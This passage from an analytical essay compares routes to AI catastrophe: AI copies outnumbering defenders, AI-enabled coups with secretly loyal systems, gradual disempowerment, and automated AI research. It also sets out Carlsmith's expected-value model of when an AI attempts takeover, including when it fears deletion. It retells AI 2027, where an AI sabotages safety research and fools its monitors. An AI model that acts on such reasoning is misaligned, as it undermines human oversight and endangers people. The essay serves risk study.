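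The obvious objection is that other AIs would be on our side. Karnofsky replies that a balance of power between AIs doesn't help if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against us. That's true, but he assumes from the start that this condition holds. Suppose five developers each run 20 million copies of their AI. If one developer's systems rebel, they face 80 million other copies as well as the world's armies. If all five developers used similar training methods and made the same mistake, there may be no AIs on our side.

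So the argument depends on how similar the systems' goals are and how well they can coordinate, neither of which can be inferred from the number of copies. There is little evidence so far. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same unauthorised action, but hundreds of others didn't. The attack also happened during a test, which is very different from a war against humanity.

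Karnofsky's calculation shows that human-level AI could become dangerous without becoming more intelligent, though not necessarily as soon as someone trains the first such system.

### Seizure of power by a small group

The copies don't need aims of their own if a person supplies them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the fact that would-be dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and either group can bring a coup down by refusing. AI could remove that obstacle in roughly five steps:

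1. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company gains control of systems that can do the work of officials and soldiers.
2. That person makes the systems loyal to them. A leader with formal authority could do so openly, while a developer could train in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect.
3. Ministries, police forces and armies replace staff with these systems because they are cheaper, or because rival states are doing the same.
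4. The group takes over, either suddenly with autonomous weapons or by gradually disabling courts and elections.
5. It stays in power because it no longer needs the cooperation of the people it rules.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mostly have very advanced AI in mind. One of their routes, exclusive access to systems that are superhuman at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuasion and hacking, belongs in the next band. Replacing staff requires less capable AI. An AI police analyst only has to be as good as the person it replaces, provided it never refuses an order. The group needs AI that can run an administration and analyse intelligence, and enough drones or robots to replace the soldiers who might refuse.

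The robots are the least plausible part of this scenario at human-level capability. Software can't occupy a parliament building, and it takes years to equip an army with autonomous weapons. But a small loyal force in the capital might be enough for a coup if AI also disrupted everyone else's communications.

Governments and developers have some good defences. Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules that forbid AI from helping with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. If there are three suppliers, a plotter who corrupts one controls only part of the state's AI. These measures work less well when the person who wants power also writes the rules or appoints the auditors, which is a reason to give those jobs to outsiders.

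A human coup could easily make an AI takeover more likely, even though a dictator wouldn't want to share power. If the group that seizes power replaces human officials and soldiers with AI, nobody is left to check the AI, so it would be easier for a system with hidden aims to take over next. An analyst who treats the two outcomes as alternatives will underestimate the risk of an AI takeover.

### Gradual disempowerment

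Humanity could also lose control without anyone plotting it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. The first is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The second, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true, is that these systems need human labour and thought to function, so they can't neglect people for long.

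The process starts with ordinary business decisions:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at most jobs, including management. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't.
2. People and firms expect more automation, so they invest less in human skills. That makes the next replacement easier.
3. Wages stop being the main way people get money. Labour now receives around 60 per cent of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. As people's income falls, companies have less reason to make what people want.
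4. Governments raise more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers, so they have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. AI also takes over policing and defence, so officials can no longer refuse orders and protest loses much of its force.
5. AI produces and selects more of what people read and watch, and supplies more of their company. Ideas can then spread without benefiting people, as long as they suit the machines.

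There is a small early example of the last step. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona known as Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, which then entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 405B, another company's model, would behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. The harm was slight, but the pattern spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

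The end state could be *relative* disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on benefits or investments but no longer decide much, or *absolute* disempowerment, in which they compete with AI for land and energy and some can't afford to live. Kulveit and colleagues consider extinction plausible in the long run.

This could happen even if no AI were deceptive or hostile and each system did exactly what its owner asked. It requires AI that is broad and reliable enough to do nearly every job, including those workers would otherwise move into. Less capable systems would leave those jobs to people, which is the main reason this scenario needs a higher capability band than Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, where separate harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. AI that works only at a computer would also leave people their physical jobs, so labour's share of income couldn't approach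 zero until robots improved too.

The most natural remedy is to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise predicts that much of the risk management will consist of meeting people's needs after AI has displaced them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that paying everyone an income moves the problem from the economy to the state, because people would depend on a government that no longer needs them. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which often depend less on their citizens and are less accountable to them.

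Oil states are useful evidence about whether people keep political power when the economy no longer depends on their work, but they don't settle the question. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived. Pensioners also keep their votes and much of their influence after they stop working. But in both cases, human workers still staff the courts, the police and the army, and nobody has seen what happens when those jobs are automated too.

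People might notice the danger and use one institution to correct another, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can flow in either direction. Governments regulate companies, but tobacco companies spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. This example shows only that checks can fail, since many governments did eventually restrict smoking despite the industry's wealth. The more worrying possibility is that people notice too late. In the economic simulations behind one of the paper's graphs, wages rise during the early stages of automation and then collapse before it is complete, so a government that tracked only wages would see them improve for years before the collapse.

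Another objection is that loyal AI advisers could warn people and help them cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its user isn't enough, because competition would still push everyone to delegate. They may underrate how much good advisers would help. If millions of people had a trustworthy AI that understood the problem, they could negotiate a way out more easily than they could today. We can only guess how much more easily, and Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

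### Automated AI research

AI research is mostly computer work, so human-level systems could do much of it. A developer could use them to build superhuman systems, which makes automated research the most likely way for AI to advance beyond human level.

Anthropic publishes an index of AI's share of the company's research and development work. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

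The figures come from Anthropic's internal messages and documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so outsiders can't easily check them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to its staff's.

Even if the index is accurate, it doesn't say how much faster the research goes. Suppose that 26 per cent of the work is at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent below that, and that each share of the work used to take the same share of the time. If AI makes the AL3 work s times as fast and the AL4 work r times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

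speed-up = 1 / (0.10 + 0.64 / s + 0.26 / r)

The same index can fit different overall speedups. If AI makes the AL3 work 1.2 times as fast and the AL4 work 3 times as fast, research as a whole goes 1.4 times as fast. If AI makes the AL3 work twice as fast and the AL4 work instant, research goes 2.4 times as fast.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. According to Benzinga's summary in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI had made research significantly faster, though the company didn't yet believe it was twice as fast. METR later estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled.

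Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. He notes that others at METR disagree. AI-written code may well be longer, and doubling each researcher's output wouldn't double progress if researchers were all waiting for the same computers.

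Benchmark scores have risen quickly too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is easier than deciding which experiment to run, so this is better evidence about AI's ability to assist scientists than about its ability to do science independently.

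### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI that speeds up research doesn't necessarily set off a runaway process. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the test is whether progress would keep accelerating if neither computing power nor the number of human researchers grew.

Their basic model follows two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing it takes to train a model to a given level. On one measure, based on the 2019 model GPT-2, it improved 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The other quantity is AI capability. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if:

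a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms are 1 per cent more efficient. It will be low if the easy ideas have already been found. The number b is the percentage change in that rate when AI is 1 per cent more capable, and c is the percentage change in capability when algorithms are 1 per cent more efficient.

With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.6 for c, the total is 0.7, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, b rises to 1.0 and the total reaches 1, which gives steady exponential growth. Any further rise in b makes growth accelerate. So the threshold may be close even when little seems to be happening.

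Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate with real data. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that, since coding agents appeared, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point. Over ten points, 9 per cent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain and 15 per cent to a fourfold one. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon.

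Several bottlenecks could keep it below the threshold. Researchers may still have to choose the experiments, and running them takes computing power that better AI reasoning alone can't supply. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but it also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to limit progress and computing power to matter more over time.

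A lack of self-sustaining acceleration is only mildly reassuring, because computing power is growing. New data centres could help AI cross the human-level band quickly, even if the feedback would fade without them. Substantial acceleration could also come before AI does all the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

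### How long the band might last

Suppose that AI would take four years to cross the band at the current pace, but the pace doubles after each quarter of the distance. The four quarters then take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, so the crossing takes just under two years instead of four. If progress stalls, AI may stay in the band for decades.

The scenarios need different amounts of time. The estimates below are judgements, not measurements.

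| Scenario | What has to happen first | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins by numbers | Copies multiply and find servers that people can't shut down | A few years at recent costs |
| A small group seizes power | A government or army comes to rely on AI that obeys the group | Months if it already uses such AI, otherwise years |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI replaces most paid work, and states stop depending on citizens | A decade or more |

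If AI went from human-level to superhuman in two years, gradual disempowerment would have almost no time to happen while systems were still at human level. Firms take years to reorganise, because even those that want to replace their staff have to deal with contracts, regulators and old software. Long before they finished, someone would have systems far more capable than human experts, and the world would face the risk of takeover by one of them.

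Gradual disempowerment therefore requires AI to keep improving until it can replace nearly all human work, but not so fast that a more sudden scenario happens first. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh both assume uninterrupted technological progress in their gradual accounts. If progress stalled halfway through the band, people would probably keep enough jobs to retain much of their influence.

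The process could also continue after AI surpasses human level. Superhuman systems that stayed under their owners' control would be even better at replacing workers, so the danger would remain even if AI passed through the human-level range quickly. But an analyst couldn't then assume that AI stays at human level while society slowly changes.

Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at other economically valuable work. A developer could then have superhuman AI researchers while most companies still employed people. That would leave more time for gradual disempowerment, but it would also give the developer's leaders a growing advantage over everyone else, which a small group would need to seize power.

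## Scenarios that need superhuman systems

The superhuman band begins just above the best human experts and has no upper limit. Human-level AIs might defeat humanity if there were enough of them, but a single system would have to be superhuman to take over the world. How capable it would have to be depends mostly on how much opposition it meets.

### The classic takeover argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known argument that a superhuman AI would take over. Carlsmith has reconstructed it in a way that shows how much depends on the AI's abilities. In outline:

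| | Premise | Does it rest on capability? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Developers will build AI agents that make and carry out plans, and that care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful | Partly. Planning is a capability, but caring about outcomes is not |
| 2 | Some of these agents will be able to take over the world very easily, by many different routes | Entirely |
| 3 | Most goals that such an agent might have would be at least slightly easier to achieve after a takeover | Partly. The agent has to be able to seize a world worth having |
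| 4 | The agent will find a route that doesn't involve anything it strongly objects to doing | Yes, because premise 2 supplies the routes |
| 5 | An attempt is so likely to succeed that the agent can ignore the consequences of failure | Yes, because premise 2 makes success likely |
| 6 | The agent will therefore choose to take over | Follows from premises 1 to 5 |

Premise 3 is a version of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI that manages pensions and one that designs bridges could both benefit from more money and computers. In Bostrom's most extreme example, an AI whose only task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists.

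That plan makes sense only if takeover requires almost no effort or risk from the AI. If an attempt had even a 1 per cent chance of ending with the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the AI would probably do better to leave the world alone. Carlsmith suspects that many people are sceptical about AI takeover because they doubt premise 2, and that they would worry much more if they accepted it.

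A shorter version of the argument assumes less. In *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, the AI systems only have to be better than a human at many economically valuable tasks, including strategic decisions. Their goals differ from people's, and their better performance lets them take control, either suddenly or by gradually accumulating wealth and influence. AI Impacts considers this argument plausible but not conclusive. It leaves out premise 2, so something else has to explain how these systems come to control the future. The explanation might be their large numbers, plenty of time or the cooperation of people who trust them.

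### When an AI would choose to attempt takeover

Carlsmith sets out three groups of conditions for an AI to seek power as part of a plan. The first group concerns agency:

- The AI can search for ways to bring about an outcome, compare them and carry one out.
- Planning actually drives its behaviour. A chatbot that can write a clever heist for a novel isn't necessarily planning anything itself.
- It sticks to its plans. People often fail here, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym every day.
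- It considers takeover as an option. For that it needs to understand its own situation and see how it could get power. Someone who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't even think about seizing the café.

The AI's goals must also meet two conditions. It has to care, at least a little, about causing some outcome in the world, and it has to care about a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains nothing from hacking into extra computers if the hacking takes an hour.

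Carlsmith expects developers to build agents that meet these conditions, or come close, because such agents would be useful. A customer may want an AI that can run a week-long project or help a company grow over five years. Carlsmith is less sure about the long time horizon, since many valuable tasks are short. But an AI could acquire long-term goals by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might come to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

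The last group concerns incentives. An AI that meets all the other conditions still has to prefer its best takeover plan to its best alternative, and Carlsmith breaks that choice into five factors. He illustrates them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system, steal $10 million and flee abroad under a new identity:

| Factor | For an AI | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How good its best alternative is | How much she likes her job and salary |
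| Ambition | How much it values the power it would gain | How much she wants $10 million and a life on the run |
| Inhibition | How much it objects to what it would have to do on the way | How reluctant she is to lie and steal |
| Chance of success | How likely it thinks the plan is to work | About 50 per cent |
| Aversion to failure | How bad a failed attempt would be | How much she fears getting caught |

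These factors help answer an argument against working on this problem, listed in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*: if power is useful for almost any goal, why aren't all capable people dangerously power-seeking? Some people have strong inhibitions, and many are content with their lives. But nobody today could take over the world without a lot of help from other people, so even a ruthless person has little reason to try. Human restraint is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of how an AI would behave if it were likely to succeed.

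### The same AI at 20 and 95 per cent

A small expected-value calculation shows how the factors combine. Let S be the value the AI places on its best alternative and A the value it places on having taken over. Let I be the cost to it of doing things it objects to along the way, F the cost of failing, and p its chance of success. It attempts takeover if:

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

Suppose that S is 60 points, A is 100, I is 20 and F is 100. With a 20 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth:

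0.2 × (100 − 20) − 0.8 × 100 = −64

The alternative is worth 60, so the AI refrains. With a 95 per cent chance, the attempt is worth:

0.95 × (100 − 20) − 0.05 × 100 = 71

The AI now attempts takeover, although its goals haven't changed. The break-even point for an attempt is a success rate of about 89 per cent. Developers could watch this AI behave well for years while its chance of success was low, and learn little about what it would do once that chance passed 89 per cent.

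Changing the other values can reverse either decision:

| Chance of success | What is different | Value of attempt | Value of alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Inhibition doubles to 40 | 52 | 60 | Refrain |
| 95% | The alternative improves to 75 | 71 | 75 | Refrain |
| 95% | A new route has nothing the AI objects to | 90 | 60 | Attempt |
| 20% | The alternative falls to −80 | −64 | −80 | Attempt |

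The third row shows why the number of routes matters as well as the chance of success. If the AI objects to killing people, its inhibition may stop it when the only way to win is a war, but if it could also win by bribery or by quietly taking over companies, it may find a plan it doesn't object to. When success is certain and at least one route involves nothing objectionable, F and I no longer matter, and the AI only has to prefer a world it controls to its best alternative. The classic argument assumes this situation, which is why Carlsmith finds that it depends so heavily on takeover being easy.

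In the last row, the AI has little to lose, perhaps because it expects its developers to delete it or replace its goals, so it makes an attempt that will probably fail. Low capability therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will hold back. The calculation also assumes that AIs weigh up expected values, which they may not do.

Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which shapes the choices open to an AI, from *motivation control*, which shapes what it wants. Societies use both against crime, as when banks build vaults and parents teach their children not to steal. He thinks writers on AI risk have paid too much attention to extreme cases, in which an AI is either safe even with unlimited power or unable to do harm whatever it wants. A mixture of the two could work on an AI that would have a moderate chance of succeeding if it tried to do harm, but option control may be impossible if the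 AI is strong enough.

### Somewhat beyond experts or far beyond them

People use the word "superintelligence" for two very different kinds of system. A system somewhat more capable than the best experts can still lose, because people can switch it off if they catch it in time, rivals can outspend it, and it may need allies. A system far enough beyond the experts would be able to defeat all of this opposition. The classic argument for AI risk describes the second kind, but writers often apply its conclusion to the first.

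Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as enough of a lead to achieve "complete world domination". This is a weaker condition than premise 2, because an AI with such an advantage might be able to take over only after deceiving thousands of people for years, and might dislike that plan too much to carry it out.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible, but not obvious, that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI improved extremely quickly. By the time it arrived, slightly weaker AIs at the same company would already have spent time strengthening the company's computer security and testing ways to monitor the new system, and other companies' AIs would probably be catching up. Nobody knows how much better a true superintelligence would do than a large number of fast AIs that are only a little cleverer than people.

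In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith separates four kinds of decisive advantage:

- Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from other AIs.
- Coordination: a group of AIs could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation: people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even if each acted for itself.
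- Long-term correlation: the same would happen if they did so over a longer period.

A system far beyond human experts could take over on its own. A system only somewhat beyond experts usually depends on what other AIs do, which adds obstacles. Suppose a takeover needs AIs from three companies, and each company's AI has a 20 per cent chance of being willing. If these chances are independent, the chance that all three AIs are willing is 0.8 per cent. If all three companies made the same mistake in training, it could be close to 20 per cent.

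Allies also expect a share of the gains. If sharing lowers the value of victory in the worked example from 100 points to 70, an attempt with a 95 per cent chance of success is worth only 42.5 points, and the AI refrains. Other AIs may have goals that a takeover would frustrate, so some would fight on the human side. If the law allowed AIs to earn and keep money, a patient AI might get most of what it wanted by trading.

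People may need AIs to hold other AIs in check. If a company uses three powerful systems to guard a fourth, the fourth may have no advantage acting alone, but the four could have one if they coordinate. The company can block secret communication between them, though this gets harder as they become more capable. Even without communicating, AIs could rebel around the same time. A war or natural disaster could improve every AI's chances at once, and an AI that saw another rebel might join in, expecting to share in the victory. People would have a better chance of recovering if the rebellions came six months apart than if they came within days.

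### Two published takeover stories

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses each generation of AI to build the next. The main systems are:

| System and date in the story | Ability | Copies | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2, January 2027 | Almost as good as the top human experts at designing and running AI experiments | Thousands | Might survive if it escaped |
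| Agent-3, March 2027 | Better than the best human coders | 200,000 | Human experts still have better research judgement |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | 300,000, at about 50 times human speed | Sabotages safety research and gets caught |
| Agent-5, November 2027 | Far beyond any human at AI research; can quickly teach itself to beat top experts in other fields | 400,000, with a shared memory | Could attempt a coup, but might lose |

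Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because OpenBrain is about to let it design its successor. When researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, largely because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests.

In AI 2027, even Agent-5 judges an open coup too risky in December 2027, because people could probably still shut it down. It becomes a trusted adviser to officials and uses that position to gain influence. Though far ahead in AI research, it still faces opposition at that point. The scenario depends on Agent-5 being superb at office politics and at fooling its monitors, and on the people in charge making several bad decisions.

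In the scenario, US officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with a foreign government. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare such an AI to the Spanish conqueror Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital and destroyed it with an army mostly of local allies. The leading American and Chinese AIs also design a joint successor to enforce a treaty between them, the kind of coordination Carlsmith describes.

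Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted this sequence to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, as co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They didn't present it as likely to come true in every detail, since each added detail makes a story less likely to be right. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the timeline as something like their mode, the single most likely date. Their median for the arrival of AGI is somewhat later. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the story has defenders benefiting too little from the same technology.

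Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that any superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. Their argument rests on the far-beyond case, in which the AI surpasses humanity at almost every kind of thinking, including inventing new technology. Their illustrative story starts with a less capable AI, called Sable, that escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease. Sable only later becomes powerful enough to do without people.

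The two works need different criticism. If officials refused to give AI advisers any access to government, Agent-5 would lose its main route to power. The same refusal would hardly affect Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because they expect a far superior opponent to find another route, perhaps one nobody has thought of. Their argument is therefore harder to refute, but because it leaves the method open, an analyst can't use it to work out the least capable AI that would succeed.

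### How much power extra intelligence brings

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) questions whether being cleverer than people would give an AI much power over them. She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, so her arguments mainly concern systems near that level.

Her most important point is that people's power comes more from society than from their own intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob benefits from the discoveries of generations of other people and from banks, shops and the internet. An AI twice as clever as anyone alive wouldn't automatically have technology twice as good. Even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, the Manhattan Project took a hundred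 thousand people several years.

The best reply is that many copies of an AI can work together as a society. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, which gives them 15 million years of thinking in one year. If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, it used 300,000 years of work, which the copies would match in about a week. But much of the project was construction and production, and the copies couldn't build the factories in a week. *AI 2027* estimates that the copies would make algorithmic progress only about 50 times as fast, because they would have to wait for experiments.

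Grace accepts much of this. She expects AIs to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she thinks AI with the combined ability of a million human civilisations could probably take over. In her view, the outcome depends on how much thinking AIs do in total and how much of it they direct at gaining power. If AI did only a small share of the world's thinking for several decades, people would have time to learn how to deal with it.

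She also doubts that intelligence outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elephants don't dominate gnats despite being smarter. Grace uses chess to argue that human abilities vary widely, against the objection that humans are too alike for comparisons between them to reveal much about a far cleverer being. About 2,000 rating points separate the best and worst human players, while the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random may be as little as 400 points.

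Chess also provides evidence for the other side. Computers reached world-champion level in 1997 and kept improving, and a player rated 800 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 1 per cent of the points. But chess players start with equal forces, and a rogue AI would start without an army or any legal rights. The income figures are also limited, because they describe individuals who live under laws that others enforce and who cannot make 300,000 copies of themselves, as an AI might.

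Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult, and even a superintelligence might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. A brilliant AI prosecutor might gain little in court if the defender is an equally brilliant AI. Grace guesses that there is plenty of room above human ability overall, but notes that it varies by task. A scenario like *AI 2027* needs a lot of room in politics and persuasion. If the best human politicians are already close to the limit, Agent-5 can't be much better than them at political manoeuvring.

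Grace adds that people may refuse to give AIs power. An AI's wages may go to its owner, and an employer who can't check its motives has a reason to prefer a person with good software tools. Those tools also reduce the AI's advantage, since it has to outperform people who use AI themselves. But Agent-5 gains influence by giving advice, without needing a wage. Competition can also push people to hand over work to a system before they trust it. Anthropic already has AI do a large part of its research, though this gives AI much less power than running an army would.

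Finally, she argues that the case for expecting an AI takeover could apply equally to corporations, which pursue goals of their own and can do things no individual could. Corporations cause real problems, but they haven't ended humanity. However, they consist of people, who can refuse orders or report what they see. A company staffed entirely by copies of one AI would lack that check.

Grace's arguments are strong against the idea that a few slightly superhuman systems would quickly overpower everyone. They are weaker if there are many such systems, and they don't show that people could resist a far more capable one. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely.

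### Evidence about a level nobody has observed

Nobody can test a superintelligence before someone builds it. Engineers sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the moon landing as an example. They do so by practising in similar situations where mistakes matter less. For AI, useful practice would measure each part of the takeover argument separately.

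Researchers could study a superhuman system's chance of success by giving a strong AI fewer resources than its opponents. In a simulated network, defenders with more resources could use last year's model against attackers with this year's. If the defenders usually stopped the attacks, that would suggest the first superhuman system would face real opposition. Repeating the test with larger gaps between the models would show how quickly the defence weakens.

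In another experiment, researchers could place an AI agent in a simulated company and give it an opportunity to seize control of the servers. They could vary its incentive by setting the chance of success at 20 per cent in some runs and 95 per cent in others. If the agent behaved well only at 20 per cent, it would be following the pattern in the worked example. Good behaviour at 95 per cent as well would be more reassuring, unless the agent had recognised that it was being tested.

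Tests of coordination matter most for systems that need allies. Researchers could have one model monitor another that is breaking the rules and see whether the monitor reports it. They should compare copies of the same model with models from different companies, because copies are more likely to make the same choice, and the coordination and correlation kinds of advantage lead to a takeover only if several systems choose to seek power. He thinks research on AI coordination is neglected.

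A few small forces, including Cortés's, have conquered large societies. These cases show that a modest advantage can be enough when the attacker finds allies. But people remember successful conquests better than failed ones, so a list of famous victories makes success look more likely than it was.

Expert opinion is weaker evidence. AI Impacts reports a survey in which the median machine learning researcher appeared to give a 5 to 10 per cent chance of extinction from human-level AI. These researchers know a lot about building AI, but they have never seen a superhuman system compete with a government. AI Impacts also cautions that nobody has tested this style of reasoning against experience, and that probability estimates for an event as rare as human extinction should start low.

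All of these tests would use systems that people can still beat or understand, so they are mainly informative about the near case. An analyst can extrapolate the trends to a far more capable AI, but the further the extrapolation goes, the less reliable it gets. A defence that works against an attacker one generation ahead but fails against one three generations ahead will probably fail against anything stronger, but even a defence that works at every gap researchers can test might fail at the next one.

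## Where scenarios built on weak and strong systems contradict each other

An analyst who lists the risks from partial, human-level and superhuman systems ends up with scenarios that make different assumptions about AI. Each may be plausible alone, yet some of them can't happen in the same world. Four kinds of contradiction are common:

- One scenario gives the attacker strong AI and leaves the defender with today's tools.
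- Two scenarios need different levels of AI in the same year, and the analyst adds them together.
- An early event removes the conditions for a later one.
- The remedy for one scenario makes another more likely.

A contradiction doesn't make a scenario false, but it usually means that someone has left out an assumption or counted a risk twice.

### Strong AI for the attacker only

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the leading AIs kill nearly everyone in mid-2030 by releasing a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggering them with a chemical spray. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin objects that the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet leaves people with defences only about as good as today's.

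A world with such medicine, he argues, would also have much better protection against disease. He estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold. Rapid testing could cut it threefold, because infected people would know at once that they should isolate, and a modest boost to the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these give:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, so even measles would be unlikely to spread widely. But Buterin estimates a 10-fold to 20-fold reduction, and at 10-fold each case would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 people. An engineered pathogen might also spread more easily than measles. His estimate is rough, but it shows how much protection fairly ordinary measures could provide together.

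He is also more optimistic than most experts about computer security. An attacker who had the only AI with a superhuman ability to find bugs could do great damage for a while, but he expects software developers to get similar tools and fix the serious flaws before they release their code. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't secure the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence would have to be much weaker than *AI 2027* assumes. He wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and protects them from manipulation. Message Checker, a Taiwanese phone app, is an early example.

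These defences would work only if the attacking AI does not control the local authorities in charge of physical security, cannot hack every country's defences at once, and does not control information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. Even then, Buterin expects a war with such an AI to be extremely dangerous. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position. The AI in the earlier worked example attempted takeover when its chance of success was 95 per cent. At 80 per cent, it would refrain, because an attempt would be worth 44 points to it and its best alternative 60.

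In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the scenario's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo replies that nobody in that ending has learned how to make AI loyal to people. He says the systems that would have to invent the vaccines and find the bugs are the attackers or their allies. They could fund impressive defence projects while neglecting the ones that would stop them. Abram Demski adds that even hundreds of leading AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data.

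People might notice the sabotage. Tom Davidson suggests asking the AI and human experts separately for the 50 most promising defences. If the experts had a great idea that the AI missed, its developers would have some evidence that it was holding back and could train it not to. Kokotajlo doubts that this would persuade enough people. Experts could already list governance reforms that OpenAI isn't making, he says, but most people wouldn't take the list as proof of bad intentions. He concedes that the AI would be in a different position if everyone at the company distrusted it.

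Even a loyal AI might come too late to stop a takeover. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind the leading AI would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month lag matters less, because both a takeover and a large defence programme would need years of physical construction. This is a good reply if the attacker needs factories and drone armies, but it is weaker for a biological attack, since releasing a pathogen takes much less construction than fitting air filters in millions of buildings.

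How much a six-month lag matters also depends on how AI improves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that steady exponential growth preserves the ratio between two competitors, while faster-than-exponential growth widens it. If the power of both sides' AI doubles every six months, a defender six months behind always faces an opponent twice as powerful. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lag leaves the opponent eight times as powerful. A sudden breakthrough could let whoever finds it first pull away completely.

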